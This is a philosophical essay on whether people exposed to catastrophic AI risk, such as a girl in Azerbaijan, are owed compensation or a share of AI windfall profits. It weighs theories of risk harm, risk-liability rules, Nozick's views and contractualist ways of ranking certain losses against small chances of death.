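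Rowe argues that being put at risk is not a harm in itself, whether risk is a belief or a fact about the world. If a risk is somebody's degree of belief, as with the woman who loaded a blank, it exists only in her head and cannot set back the interests of a man on a bench who knows nothing about her. If a risk is a fact about the world, Rowe asks when the harm begins. He imagines a lottery machine with 20 balls, wired to a loaded gun that points at the man and fires if ball 13 comes out. The machine cannot harm him through risk before anyone switches it on, and once a ball has come out, there is no more risk. That leaves the seconds while the balls are tumbling. Someone who knew the position and speed of every ball could foresee that 13 would not come out. If she were looking after the man's interests, she would not pay a penny to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the risk does not set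 back the man's interests.

Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, answers Rowe by redefining probability as the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have if she knew as many of the relevant facts as it is possible to know. No such reasoner has to exist, because the facts determine the probability, much as they determine the temperature. A woman can have an interest in the temperature outside being safe for a run whether or not she has checked it. In the same way, Stefánsson argues, an undiscovered heart condition could set back her interest in safety even if it never troubled her and she died of something else.

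This also answers the lottery machine example. If perfect prediction is possible and the prediction is that 13 will stay in the machine, the probability of its being drawn was zero and the man was never at risk. If perfect prediction is not possible, he may have been at risk from the moment the balls began to move, and Rowe has given no reason to think the man's guardian should be indifferent.

Stefánsson's reply answers the objection that risk exists only in the mind, but it may not show that the sleeper was harmed. The bullet's position was already fixed when the housemate pulled the trigger. An ideal reasoner who knew that position would have put the chance of a shot at zero, so on this account the sleeper would not have been at risk and would have suffered no risk harm. Stefánsson also assumes that people have an interest in safety beyond their interest in not getting hurt, which Bowen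 denies.

### Counting the risk after the injury

Bowen has a further argument that applies whichever explanation of risk harm one prefers. Suppose someone exposes Ann to a 50 percent chance of an electric shock and Ben to a 25 percent chance of the same shock, and both then get the shock. The shock has a badness of 100, and we can assume for simplicity that the harm of being at risk is the badness multiplied by the chance.

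| | Harm of being at risk | Total if the two harms add up | What the shock adds if the total is always 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 50% chance | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Ben, 25% chance | 25 | 125 | 75 |

If the harm of being put at risk adds to the harm of the shock itself, Ann has fared worse than Ben, although both had the same shock. Most people would say the shock was equally bad for both. The result looks stranger still if the danger was natural, since few people think lightning harms one victim more than another because she was more likely to be struck.

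Finkelstein and Placani both reply that an injury absorbs the risk that led to it. Placani compares the risk to a seed and the injury to the plant that grows from it, which we wouldn't count as two separate things. On this view, Ann and Ben each suffer a total harm of 100. But the risk had already harmed Ann by 50 and Ben by only 25, so the same shock adds 50 to Ann's harm and 75 to Ben's. Bowen finds this result no more believable.

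Something similar happens with property. If a flood ruins half of one house and a quarter of another, and fire then destroys both, the first owner loses less in the fire, which isn't puzzling. But after the flood, a surveyor could list the damage to each house. Someone who thinks that Ann has already lost 50 before the shock would have to say what is missing from her life by then, and that is hard to do with the arguments from preference, autonomy and dignity.

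Risk can matter even if it is not a harm. Adler distinguishes between how to choose an action and how well a life went. Risk plainly matters to the choice. If two policies are alike except that one gives someone a higher chance of dying early, that is normally a reason to choose the other. But suppose two possible lives of the same woman have the same dates of birth and death and the same experiences, and differ only in that one carried a higher chance of an early death. Adler sees no reason, apart from a very unusual preference, to call that life worse. So one can think that the housemate should never have picked up the revolver and still think that the sleeper lost nothing.

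Bowen suggests that people may have a right that others not come close to harming them. A ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball balanced on the tip of a cone are both still, but a breath of wind would move only the one on the cone. The housemate left the sleeper's life as precarious as that ball, and may have violated her rights even though she survived.

### A danger with no track record

Frequencies exist for revolvers, aircraft engines and heart disease, but not for superintelligent machines, because nobody has ever built one. Someone could estimate the risk by placing AI in a larger group. One candidate is powerful new technologies, none of which has yet wiped out humanity. Another is encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, which have often gone badly for the less capable species. The two groups suggest very different numbers, and there is no agreed way to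 choose between them, so if risk means frequency, the girl's exposure has no definite size.

If risk means belief, it is easy to quantify. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes the Bayesian ideal of rationality, under which people should assign a definite probability to every statement about the world. A developer may then put the chance of extinction at 1 percent while a critic puts it at 50 percent. The girl's exposure is then 50 times greater by the critic's estimate than by the developer's, though the girl and the technology are the same. Rowe would point out that neither belief affects her life.

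Adler thinks beliefs about risk can make a life go worse in only two ways. The person at risk may be afraid, and the person who creates the risk may be treating her with contempt. A girl who has never heard of AI is not afraid of it, and contempt would be hard to prove against a developer who sincerely thought the danger was negligible.

Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would have, and he uses frequencies where they are available. This is probably the most promising reading of risk for AI, because evidence can come from laboratory tests, near misses and arguments about how the systems work, even without a track record. Most policy decisions involve some uncertainty about the probabilities, as *Three conceptions of risk* observes. Experts can often give a range, but for AI that range is very wide.

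But evidence about a risk can change when nothing has happened to the people exposed to it. Suppose experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, then lower it to 1 percent after discovering that the systems were safer than they had thought. If the girl's exposure was a loss, either four-fifths of that loss has disappeared without anyone giving her anything, or she never lost that much and the fund has overpaid her. Waiting for better evidence could help the fund avoid this mistake, but the more complete the evidence became, the closer the chance would come to zero or one, and Perry's argument would apply again.

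The timing makes this worse, because a windfall fund would have most of its money only after powerful AI had succeeded, and by then some of the danger might have passed. For that part of the danger, the girl would be like the sleeper the next morning. Paying her for a loss would mean relying on a kind of harm that philosophers have not established even in the case of the six-chamber revolver, where the odds are known.

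### Fear, precautions and changed plans

The case changes if the housemate confesses at breakfast. The sleeper may then be terrified, lose sleep, buy a lock, spend weeks at friends' houses or move out. Bowen grants that the housemate might harm her in all of these ways. These are outcome harms, though different from being shot, so they don't depend on the disputed idea that risk is itself a harm. They can also be recorded, for example by the price of the lock and the dates of the nights she lost sleep.

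These harms depend on what a person believes, which can be far from the actual danger. Suppose a reckless driver has a one in a thousand chance of hitting you, but you think it is one in two. Your fear is real, and he may well be to blame for some of it, but its intensity comes largely from your own estimate. Courts have had to decide when this kind of fear deserves damages. With AI, the gap between belief and danger could be enormous because there is no record of past cases to check estimates against. One person may lie awake after watching a documentary while a neighbour who faces the same danger never thinks about it.

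In a 2025 YouGov survey, roughly four in ten Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Concern is much weaker than distress, however, and someone who is somewhat concerned about extinction may still sleep soundly. Questions like this do not measure how many people have lost sleep, paid for therapy or given up a plan, so the answers are a poor basis for estimating what a fund would owe.

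Some people have changed their plans because of the risk from AI. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of extinction from AI, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he does not put money into a retirement account because he does not expect the world to be around. If he is wrong, he will be poorer in old age than he needed to be, a loss that can be measured in dollars. But he will have partly chosen that loss, and he will have had the money to spend in the meantime. A fund that compensated people for changed plans would have to decide whether each change was reasonable, which would require an estimate of the danger, and nobody can agree on one.

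People can suffer these harms only if they know about the risk. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of about one in seven adults had heard nothing at all about AI. The girl in Azerbaijan has lost no sleep over the risk and changed no plans. A fund that compensated fear and precautions would pay people who follow the news about AI and give her nothing, although she bears the same risk. To give her a claim of this kind, the fund would have to tell her about the danger and frighten her.

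## If exposure is not a harm, can it still earn a payment?

People sometimes owe money without having caused a loss. A man who walks across a farmer's field without permission may have to pay her a token sum even if he damages nothing, because he had no right to be there. If the girl in Azerbaijan has a claim of this kind, she could be owed money even though nobody can say what she has lost by being exposed to the risk.

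### A wrong without a loss

Nearly everyone agrees that the housemate with the revolver wronged the sleeper, but it is less clear what she owes the sleeper. She should apologise, get rid of the gun and probably move out. If she also offered £500, the sleeper might wonder how she chose the amount, because there is no repair bill to set it, as there is when a driver dents a car.

The right remedy depends partly on what made the act wrong. The philosophers Jean Hampton and Rahul Kumar think that people who create certain risks deny the worth of those they endanger. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, is unconvinced. She thinks trying to shoot someone in the head is wrong mainly because it could have killed him, not because it expressed contempt. Neither view leads directly to a payment. If Hampton and Kumar are right, an apology or a public admission of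 fault addresses the wrong directly, and money would mostly show that the apology was serious. If Fried is right, the obvious response is to prevent such acts.

Two law professors at the University of Haifa have worked out what a court could do. At present a careless driver who just misses a pedestrian is not liable to him for negligence. Adar and Perry (2022), in *Negligence Without Harm*, would let people sue over unreasonable risks that have not injured them. (This is Ronen Perry, not the Stephen Perry who argued that risk is not a harm.) They think it inconsistent for the law to impose a duty of care and then ignore every breach of it that happens to hurt nobody. But they rule out ordinary damages, because "there can be no compensation in the absence of harm". They suggest other remedies:

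- an injunction, which is a court order to stop the activity or take precautions;
- nominal damages, a trivial sum that records the violation of a right;
- punitive damages, if the conduct was outrageous;
- disgorgement, which takes away what the wrongdoer gained, usually the money saved on precautions;
- risk-based damages, equal to the expected harm and meant mainly to make people more careful.

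Suppose an AI developer saved $50 million by skipping safety tests. If a court took that money and divided it among eight billion people, each would get less than a cent. Paying each person nominal damages of one dollar would cost $8 billion. Adar and Perry recognise that exposed people could use up a wrongdoer's money before the injured were paid. For mass exposure, they suggest courts might allow only an injunction or a single punitive award. So even under a proposal that would let everyone exposed sue, most would get no money.

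These remedies also require that the risk was unreasonable. A developer might have wronged nobody if it took every sensible precaution and the project's expected benefits far outweighed its dangers.

### Liability for the risk itself

A theory by the philosopher David McCarthy could require even that careful developer to pay. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) argues that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. Even driving past someone would infringe her right, but McCarthy, drawing on the work of Judith Jarvis Thomson, holds that people may sometimes infringe a right. Suppose a man suddenly needs a little of a drug to survive, and his neighbour, who is away on holiday, has plenty. He may take some, but because it was hers he must make it up to her afterwards. Similarly, people may drive because the good it does outweighs the small danger, but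 they still owe something to those they endanger.

Drivers don't pay the pedestrians they pass, but McCarthy argues that those pedestrians can still be fully compensated for the risk. If a woman exposes a man to a one in ten chance of losing $100, she could pay him $10 now or guarantee to pay him $100 if he suffers the loss. With the guarantee, he ends up no worse off either way, so his prospects are as good as if she had never endangered him.

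McCarthy calls the immediate payment the Direct Payment Rule and the guarantee the Natural Lottery Rule. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, add a Hybrid rule. The table shows how the three would work if a company exposed 1,000 people to a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 each.

| Rule | What the company owes | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
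| Direct Payment | $100 to each person | all 1,000 people |
| Natural Lottery | $10,000 to each person who suffers the loss | about 10 people |
| Hybrid | $100,000 towards a common pool | anyone injured by a risk that others created |

The expected cost is $100,000 in each case. McCarthy thinks the Natural Lottery Rule should govern most risks because it is much easier to run. With a risk of one in 10,000, direct payment would mean 10,000 payments for every one under the guarantee. The guarantee also works even if no one knows the probability, which would be a great help with AI.

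On this theory, paying the injured often compensates the exposed too. British banks, for example, already have to refund their customers after many scams. By McCarthy's reasoning, this guarantee compensates a customer for most of the risk of a scam call from a cloned voice, even if the call never comes. A windfall fund that reliably paid people injured by AI would likewise compensate everyone exposed to those injuries, at no extra cost. But a guarantee compensates people only if the money will be there. If small payments to the exposed left the fund unable to pay the injured, they would weaken everyone's guarantee.

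Under the Hybrid rule, people who impose risks pay into a fund, and the money goes to those who are injured. In an example from Handfield and Pisciotta, ten drivers each expose each of the other nine to a 5 percent risk of a $200 injury. Every driver is liable for $90, whether or not she injures anyone, and the total of $900 matches the expected cost of the injuries. A windfall fund run this way would charge AI companies according to the danger they created, which would give them a reason to be careful, and would spend the money on people who had been hurt.

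### Where a guarantee is worthless

Some injuries are too severe to compensate for afterwards. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a case from McCarthy's *Liability and Risk* (1996) in which scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor named Jones to radiation. The exposure slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer that would not show for some time. If she gets the cancer, no sum is likely to make up for it. But the added risk is small, and she might have accepted it beforehand for a reasonable price. Handfield and Pisciotta therefore think it might be best for the scientists to pay her now, whether or not she later falls ill.

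The best argument for paying the girl in Azerbaijan for the risk itself is probably that she resembles Jones. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, one of several critics of this argument, objected that liability for risk cannot explain why the law makes only careless people pay, or why damages match the victim's actual loss. Handfield and Pisciotta reply that a promise to cover the actual loss is what compensates someone for the risk. As for carelessness, the theory can count a risk as imposed only when somebody has been careless. That would bring it close to existing law, but the girl would then have no claim against a careful developer.

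Stephen Perry's work suggests another objection. If risk is not a harm, and negligence law makes people pay only for harms, then nobody should pay for a mere risk. Handfield and Pisciotta accept that risk is not a harm but deny that only harms can call for compensation. They think creating a risk can be a wrong, depending on what a reasonable person could have known at the time. So the housemate cannot excuse herself by pointing out that the chamber was empty. This is a good answer to Perry, but it does not show that the wrong calls for money. Handfield and Pisciotta also grant that the ordinary account, on which people pay for harm they wrongfully caused, probably describes legal practice better.

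Fried objects that if putting others at risk were enough to make conduct wrong, nearly all conduct would be wrong, and if it isn't enough, some other test must decide which conduct is wrong. She thinks that test is, in practice, a comparison of costs and benefits. Her objection is a serious problem for a theory of what to allow but less serious for a theory of what to compensate, and Fried insists on separating the two. In her example, a vaccine against AIDS saves thousands of people and kills one. The regulator was right to approve it, and the dead person's family may still be due compensation. A government could likewise think it right to let companies build powerful AI and still think that the people those companies endangered should get something.

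### Nozick on fear and permission

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks why a society should forbid any act outright if it could instead let people do as they like, provided they compensate their victims. He pictures each person's rights as a boundary around her. Someone who crosses the boundary compensates her fully if the payment leaves her no worse off than if he had not crossed it. The discussion is part of Nozick's defence of the minimal state. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, judges that this defence fails at every step, but the question about payment can be considered separately.

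Nozick's answer is partly about fear. If you told a man that you might break his arm next month, and that you would pay him $2,000 if you did, he would spend the month afraid even though the sum would fully cover the injury. If you then broke someone else's arm instead, that person would get the $2,000 and the first man would get nothing for his fear. You could offer to pay everyone who had been afraid, but hardly anyone could afford that, and people would still worry about threats they had not heard of. Nozick concludes that society should forbid acts that people dread even when they expect full compensation. Taking someone's car and paying for it afterwards causes no such dread, so acts of that kind may be permissible with payment if asking the owner first is impossible or very expensive.

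No company could negotiate with eight billion people, which might be a reason to allow AI development on condition of payment. But some people dread it, and the more basic objection is that nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. Nozick points out that if an act is allowed only when its victims are compensated, and compensation is impossible, the act is in effect forbidden. This gives the girl much stronger grounds to demand that the project be stopped or made safe than to demand money.

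It is not decisive, because the project might never injure her, and Nozick was much less sure about risks than about injuries. A ban on every act with some chance of killing someone would stop all traffic. Fried quotes Nozick's admission that it is "difficult to imagine a principled way" for a theory of natural rights to determine which probabilities are too high.

Nozick also objects that full compensation divides the benefits of an exchange unfairly and arbitrarily. Suppose a developer would pay up to $1,000 for a woman's permission to put her at some risk, and she would accept $200 or more. Any price in between would leave both better off. Full compensation would give her exactly $200, just enough to leave her no worse off, and the developer would keep the whole $800 gain. Nozick contrasts this with "market compensation", the price the two would have agreed on if they had bargained beforehand.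 So a person might receive full compensation for a risk and still fairly complain that she got too small a share of the gain it made possible.

### A share of the gains

Bostrom and colleagues make a related complaint on behalf of the girl. Their argument is short, and one premise has to be filled in:

1. Building superintelligence would carry some risk of killing everyone.
2. The risk would fall even on people who take no part in the project and have not agreed to it.
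3. If the project succeeds, it will bring very large gains.
4. It is unfair to make people carry part of a venture's risk and give them no matching part of its gains.
5. Therefore, if the project succeeds, everyone who carried the risk should get a matching share.

Bostrom and colleagues leave the fourth step unstated, writing only that fairness norms "therefore require" the girl to receive some of the benefits. No step assumes that the risk made her life worse, so doubts about whether risk is a harm do not affect the argument. Bostrom and colleagues address it to people who already care about fairness, because their aim is to find policies that many moral outlooks could support, without defending any one of them.

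The usual model for the fourth step is an investor, who risks her money and shares the profit. The girl hasn't invested or agreed to anything, but people can have a claim to winnings from a bet they didn't agree to. Suppose a broker secretly takes a client's savings, bets them on a horse, wins, and puts the savings back. The client has lost nothing, but most people would still say at least some of the winnings are hers.

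The broker needed the client's savings to place his bet, whereas AI developers don't need the girl, whose life they endanger only as a side effect. Nozick considers a similar distinction, between using something in production and damaging it along the way, and rejects it because "dumping grounds for effects" also have a market price. A factory that needs somewhere to put its waste has to pay for the land. Similarly, developers who needed everyone's consent to go ahead would have to pay people to accept the risk.

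Another worry is that the argument would give people a share in every dangerous business near them. In much of ordinary life, the risks roughly even out. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, and all get to drive. With superintelligence, a few companies would endanger everyone, and the girl would endanger nobody in return. But she might benefit even without a payment from a fund. If things go well, Bostrom and colleagues expect great advances in medicine and perhaps very long lives for people already alive. If new medicines reached her village at a price she could afford, she would already have part of her share.

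The argument does not lead directly to the Risk Compensation Principle, which requires payment for probable harm and so depends on either the disputed idea that risk is a harm or something like McCarthy's right. With McCarthy's theory behind it, the principle makes good sense, because the cases it emphasizes most, such as the victim's death, are those in which a guarantee of later payment is worthless. The same reasoning gives little support to paying people exposed to scams or faulty medical software if a fund will reliably pay those who are injured.

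So the fairness argument supports a share in the benefits at least as well as it supports damages, and probably better. It gives little guidance on how large the share should be. Bostrom and colleagues ask for a "reasonable degree" of compensation or benefit-sharing. A six-year-old has perhaps 75 years to lose and a man of 90 has only a few, so equal shares may not be fair even if everyone faces the same chance of death.

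If the girl is a partner with a claim to a share of the profit, she would also be paid after people with claims to compensation from the same companies. A business normally pays its debts, including damages to people it has injured, before its owners divide the profit. The laid-off woman would gain from this only if the companies owed her something for her lost job, which is doubtful.

Bostrom and colleagues offer another argument for sharing that does not depend on exposure. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or who will profit, and an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. Almost everyone should therefore welcome something like insurance, under which the winners give up part of their gains. But insurance pays people for whom things went badly, so the girl would have a claim if she stayed poor and the laid-off woman would have one if she could not find work.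 Neither would have a claim just for having been at risk.

### Payment before, or not at all

Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid, so any payment for the risk of it must be made while people are still alive. The Natural Lottery Rule cannot provide such a payment.

Companies could pay people before the danger arrives, so that people could spend the money whatever happened next. But the windfall would not yet exist, and companies still losing money could pay very little.

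The other is to promise a payment that is due only if humanity survives. This reverses McCarthy's guarantee, which pays only if the harm occurs, but it can improve a person's prospects in a similar way. If the chance of survival is 90 percent, a promise of $1,000 is worth $900 in expectation, ignoring that money may matter more or less to people in a richer future. To give someone an expected $1,000, the fund would have to promise about $1,111. A riskier project would have to promise more, because the payment would be less likely to happen.

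The promise improves her prospects only if somebody makes it before the danger and can be held to it. The Windfall Clause would meet this condition if companies signed early and courts enforced it. A tax enacted after the danger had passed would not, because nobody had promised the girl anything while she was at risk. She might still have a fair claim to the money, but on grounds other than improved prospects.

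A survival payment gives an exposed person nothing if the catastrophe happens, so someone who cared only about that outcome would find the promise worthless, however large it was. It is also possible that no payment could justify the risk. McCarthy thinks some risks are so great that no amount of good would make it permissible to impose them, except in cases such as self-defence. If building superintelligence turned out to be one of these risks, the companies could not make it acceptable by offering a dividend.

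### Dangers past and dangers continuing

Part of the danger may have passed by the time a windfall fund pays out. Whether the people who were exposed to it are still owed a payment depends on why they were owed one in the first place.

If the companies wronged her by running an unjustified risk, her survival does not undo the wrong, just as the housemate still owes an apology the next morning. Adar and Perry would in some cases allow nominal damages for a risk that has passed, as an official acknowledgement. They see no point in an injunction once there is nothing left to prevent.

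If the girl was guaranteed payment only in case of injury, she is owed nothing once the danger ends without injury. If she should have been paid directly for the exposure, she could still be owed that money after the danger ends. An insurer who covers a house for a year is still owed the premium if no fire breaks out, because the insurer carried the risk. The girl carried a risk too, but she had no contract, and an unpaid premium is a debt mainly because the homeowner agreed to pay it.

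A claim to a share of the gains is just as strong after the danger has passed. Partners normally divide the profit after a venture has succeeded, when most of the risk is behind them. A claim of this kind therefore fits a windfall fund best, since the fund's money and the girl's share would depend on the same success.

Continuing danger calls for a different response from past danger, because the girl can still ask the companies to reduce it. Bnefsi (2023), in *Ways to Reform the Law*, proposes a new legal claim for the "infliction of precarity", meaning putting someone at persistent and heightened risk. He thinks this harms people by reducing their ability to keep their lives secure. This is another version of the disputed idea that risk is a harm, but the emphasis on persistence is useful because people might live alongside dangerous AI systems for decades, whereas a single trigger pull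 is over in a second.

A real fund would probably have to deal with both past and continuing exposure. Suppose the windfall arrives in 2045, after ten years in which the chance of catastrophe was 1 percent a year, and the danger continues at the same rate. Someone alive for all ten years would have faced a combined risk of about 9.6 percent. To pay people for past exposure, the fund's administrators would need to know who was alive in each of those years. If the girl's grandmother died of old age in 2044, she would have been exposed for nine years, and her heirs could ask for her share. A baby born in 2045 would have no past exposure. An equal dividend to every living person would give the baby a full share and the grandmother nothing, which makes sense if AI's wealth belongs to everybody but not if the money is for having been at risk.

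## Should a certain loss come before a small chance of a far greater one?

Even if exposure to risk qualifies people for a payment, the fund still has to decide whether to pay them or the people already harmed first. Suppose the man in Ohio lost $20,000 to the scammer, and the girl in Azerbaijan faces a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. His loss is certain but much smaller than the one she risks. Moral theories rank the two claims differently, mainly because they differ on how much a chance of death should count and whether many people's small chances add up to something large.

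### Adding up expected losses

The simplest way to compare the two is to multiply each loss by its probability. For the girl, this requires putting a money value on death. Governments use the value of a statistical life, the value of preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If workers want an extra $1,300 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying on the job, then 10,000 of them together want $13 million for one expected death, roughly the figure American regulators use. At that value, a 1 percent chance of death counts as a loss of $130,000, more than six times what the man lost. The two losses would be equal if the value of a statistical life were $2 million.

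The price depends on income, because poor people can spend less on safety. Average income in Azerbaijan is roughly a tenth of the American level. If the price were scaled down in proportion, the girl's risk would count as a loss of about $13,000, and the man would come first. Few people would want to defend that ranking. A utilitarian, who aims at the greatest total well-being, would count her life as much as an American child's.

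But the $130,000 measures the danger the girl faces, which a payment would not reduce. Giving the man $20,000 would erase his loss, while giving the girl the same amount would leave her with a 1 percent chance of death. A utilitarian would therefore ask how much good the cash would do, which for the girl depends on how poor she is and hardly at all on how exposed she is.

### Priority to the worse off

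The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view on which a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* gives the example of Ann, whose welfare is 50, and Bob, whose welfare is 40. On this view, ten extra units do more moral good if they go to Bob. For example, if the moral value of a life is the square root of its welfare, raising Bob from 40 to 50 adds 0.75, while raising Ann from 50 to 60 adds 0.67.

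Under the priority view, a person's claim depends on how well off they are, not on how much they have lost. If the man in Ohio still has a paid-off house and $1 million in savings, he is better off than most people alive and would come after many who never lost anything to AI. A dismissed call centre worker with no savings would come well ahead of him, and so would the girl if her family is poor. A rule that puts every harmed person first therefore needs some other justification.

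When outcomes are uncertain, supporters of the view disagree about whether to give extra weight to people whose prospects are poor on average or to people who would be badly off in a given outcome. The girl's risk counts for more under the second approach, because a child who dies at six is among the worst off of all. Suppose a full life is worth 60 to her and an early death would leave her at 6. With the square-root rule, a 1 percent chance of death lowers the weighted value of her life by about 0.035 if the rule applies to her average prospect and by about 0.053 if it applies to each outcome.

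That difference could matter a lot to a government deciding whether to allow the risk. It matters much less to a fund handing out cash after the windfall, because the money would reach the girl only if she survived, and her claim to priority would then rest on her being poor.

### What each person could reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks morality is about what people can justify to one another. On his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and the strongest single objection normally wins. In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker in a television station is getting painful electric shocks, and colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. They should free him however many millions are watching, because no single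 viewer loses anything comparable.

A contractualist comparing the man with the girl has to know how strong an objection to a mere risk is. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains the two main answers with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other independently gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

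Frick would judge the vaccines ex ante, before anyone knows which children will die. Suppose perfect health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8, and the risky one gives her 9.99 on average. A guardian who cared only about that child would pick the risky vaccine, and so would every other child's guardian. Frick concludes that the risky vaccine is the one everybody can accept. Rahul Kumar also judges risks ex ante.

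Sophia Reibetanz would judge the vaccines ex post, by the harms they can be expected to cause. If somebody is going to die, that person has a full-strength objection, even though nobody yet knows who it will be. This objection is far stronger than an objection to a paralysed leg, so Reibetanz would choose the safe vaccine. Scanlon originally agreed, but Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

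On Frick's approach, the girl's objection to the AI risk is an objection to death, discounted by 99 percent. It may still be stronger than the man's objection to losing $20,000, but it would be no stronger if eight billion people shared it. On Reibetanz's approach, a death would easily outweigh $20,000 if somebody can be expected to die.

### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what the two approaches imply about payment. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one in a million chance of being badly injured by falling aircraft debris at some point in life. Jeb is unlucky and loses his left arm. Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury and compares two rules:

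- Under ex post compensation, each person whom the debris injures gets $500,000, and nobody else gets anything.
- Under ex ante compensation, each person at risk gets 50 cents, and the injured get nothing more.

With ten expected injuries, either rule costs $5 million and is worth 50 cents in expectation to everyone under the flight path. A person who cared only about expected value would therefore be indifferent between them, but would prefer the small payment if the airlines raised it to a dollar. A contractualist who looks only at people's prospects beforehand could not object to the dollar rule. Under that rule, Jeb would lose his arm and be told that he had already been paid, which Endörfer thinks is callous.

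One reply Endörfer considers is that people would still have a duty to help Jeb, even if they owed him no compensation. He answers that if the duty covers only a bandage and a ride to hospital, leaving Jeb with nothing else is still callous when others could cheaply do much more. If the help is generous enough to be worth about $500,000 to Jeb, the ex ante approach loses its main advantage. Its supporters object that the ex post approach, which judges by results, would forbid air travel and much of ordinary life. But with that much help, Jeb's remaining burden would be small enough for the ex post approach to allow flying too.

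Another reply is that people would fear being injured and unpaid. But the chance of that is one in a million, and people live with similar chances every day. If the fear did bother them, the airlines could add a few cents to make up for it.

A better reply is that most people are risk-averse and would rather have the guarantee. Endörfer thinks a large enough payment, such as $10,000, would still persuade them. At that price, the airlines would owe ten million people $100 billion instead of an expected $5 million. Endörfer says the extra cost need not count against the scheme, because contractualists don't add up burdens and the cost might be spread thinly over many payers. This answer doesn't work for a limited fund, one too small to pay all valid claims in full, because each extra dollar for the exposed reduces what the injured receive.

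Paying both sums doesn't solve the problem either. Someone due 50 cents for the risk and $500,000 if injured would get the same expected amount from a flat dollar, so the same argument applies again.

A defender of small payments could add that 50 cents is the fair price of $500,000 of insurance against a one-in-a-million risk, so people could buy the guarantee themselves. This works only if somebody sells such insurance and people know they need it, and Jeb probably would not have bought any.

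Endörfer himself prefers to judge by results. He thinks society may allow a risky activity if it fully compensates the people who are injured, so flying is acceptable as long as Jeb gets his $500,000. Death is different because no payment makes up for it. If somebody is almost certain to die, the activity should normally stop, unless stopping it would lead to more deaths. For example, ambulances may run red lights if they save more people than they kill.

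The callousness objection is a strong reason not to treat a universal dividend as settling anyone's claim for an injury. If the fund had already sent the man in Ohio $60, it could not fairly tell him that this covered his $20,000 loss. But the objection does not show that he comes before the girl. Jeb competes with people exposed to the same debris, any of whom could have had his accident, whereas the man and the girl face different dangers. The man's loss has already happened, so it is certain on either approach, and the approaches differ over how much to discount the girl's claim.

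### One shared risk or eight billion separate ones

The answer depends on whether people would die separately or together. Suppose everyone alive faces a 1 percent chance of death.

| | A separate risk to each of 8 billion people | One risk shared by all 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99% |
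| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1% |
| Strongest objection, judged by results | a practically certain death | a 1% chance of death |

If the risks are separate, as with faulty medical software that occasionally kills a patient, the number of deaths will almost certainly lie between 79.9 and 80.1 million. Someone will die, and on Reibetanz's approach that person's objection counts in full. If the risk is shared, as with extinction, most likely no one will die from it. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable only when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, and a shared 1 percent risk falls far short of that. The ex post approach therefore gives the girl little more than the ex ante approach does.

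Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, shows that this question is awkward for ex post contractualists, who judge by results. In his examples, a government can avert a disaster either by a method that costs a man in Florida his leg or by one that endangers 40 million Californians. In one version, the second method is a giant roulette wheel that is certain to kill one Californian at random. In another, it is a gas with a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing them all. Each Californian faces the same risk in both versions, and the expected number of deaths is one in each. The wheel is certain to kill someone, and that death outweighs the leg. But with the gas, no Californian can complain of more than a 1 in 40 million chance of death, which is about as serious as the risk of an ordinary trip across the road. To treat the two versions alike, an ex post contractualist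 would have to add up 40 million tiny complaints, which contractualism was originally meant to avoid.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. A philanthropist can either pay for treatment that will save ten patients from certain death or fund AI safety research that would halve a one in a million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation but has only a one in two million chance of saving anyone. Curran argues that the philanthropist should treat the patients if he rejects unlimited adding up. He could not honestly tell them that he was letting them die because he expected to save 50 others, since he would be almost sure that the research would save nobody.

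Defenders of the exposed can answer that the girl's death would be just as bad for her if everyone else died too. It seems odd for her claim to weaken because her neighbours would die in the same event rather than in separate accidents. Curran also recognises that the argument would count against spending on many rare natural disasters, and she allows that some readers will take this as a reason to reject the limits on adding up people's claims. She is reluctant to give up either those limits or the thought that people may work to prevent catastrophes, and suspects that no theory can consistently keep both.

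The size of the risk also matters. Curran's philanthropist removes a one-in-two-million risk, roughly the risk of dying on a 40-mile drive in America. A 1 percent risk is 20,000 times greater. Even if we discount an objection to death by 99 percent because death is only 1 percent likely, it may well be stronger than an objection to losing $20,000.

### When small claims count

Most people want to add up some claims but not others. They would let one person die to save a million from losing both legs, but not to spare any number of people a headache. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has proposed that a claim should count only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and that we should then favor the side whose remaining claims add up to more.

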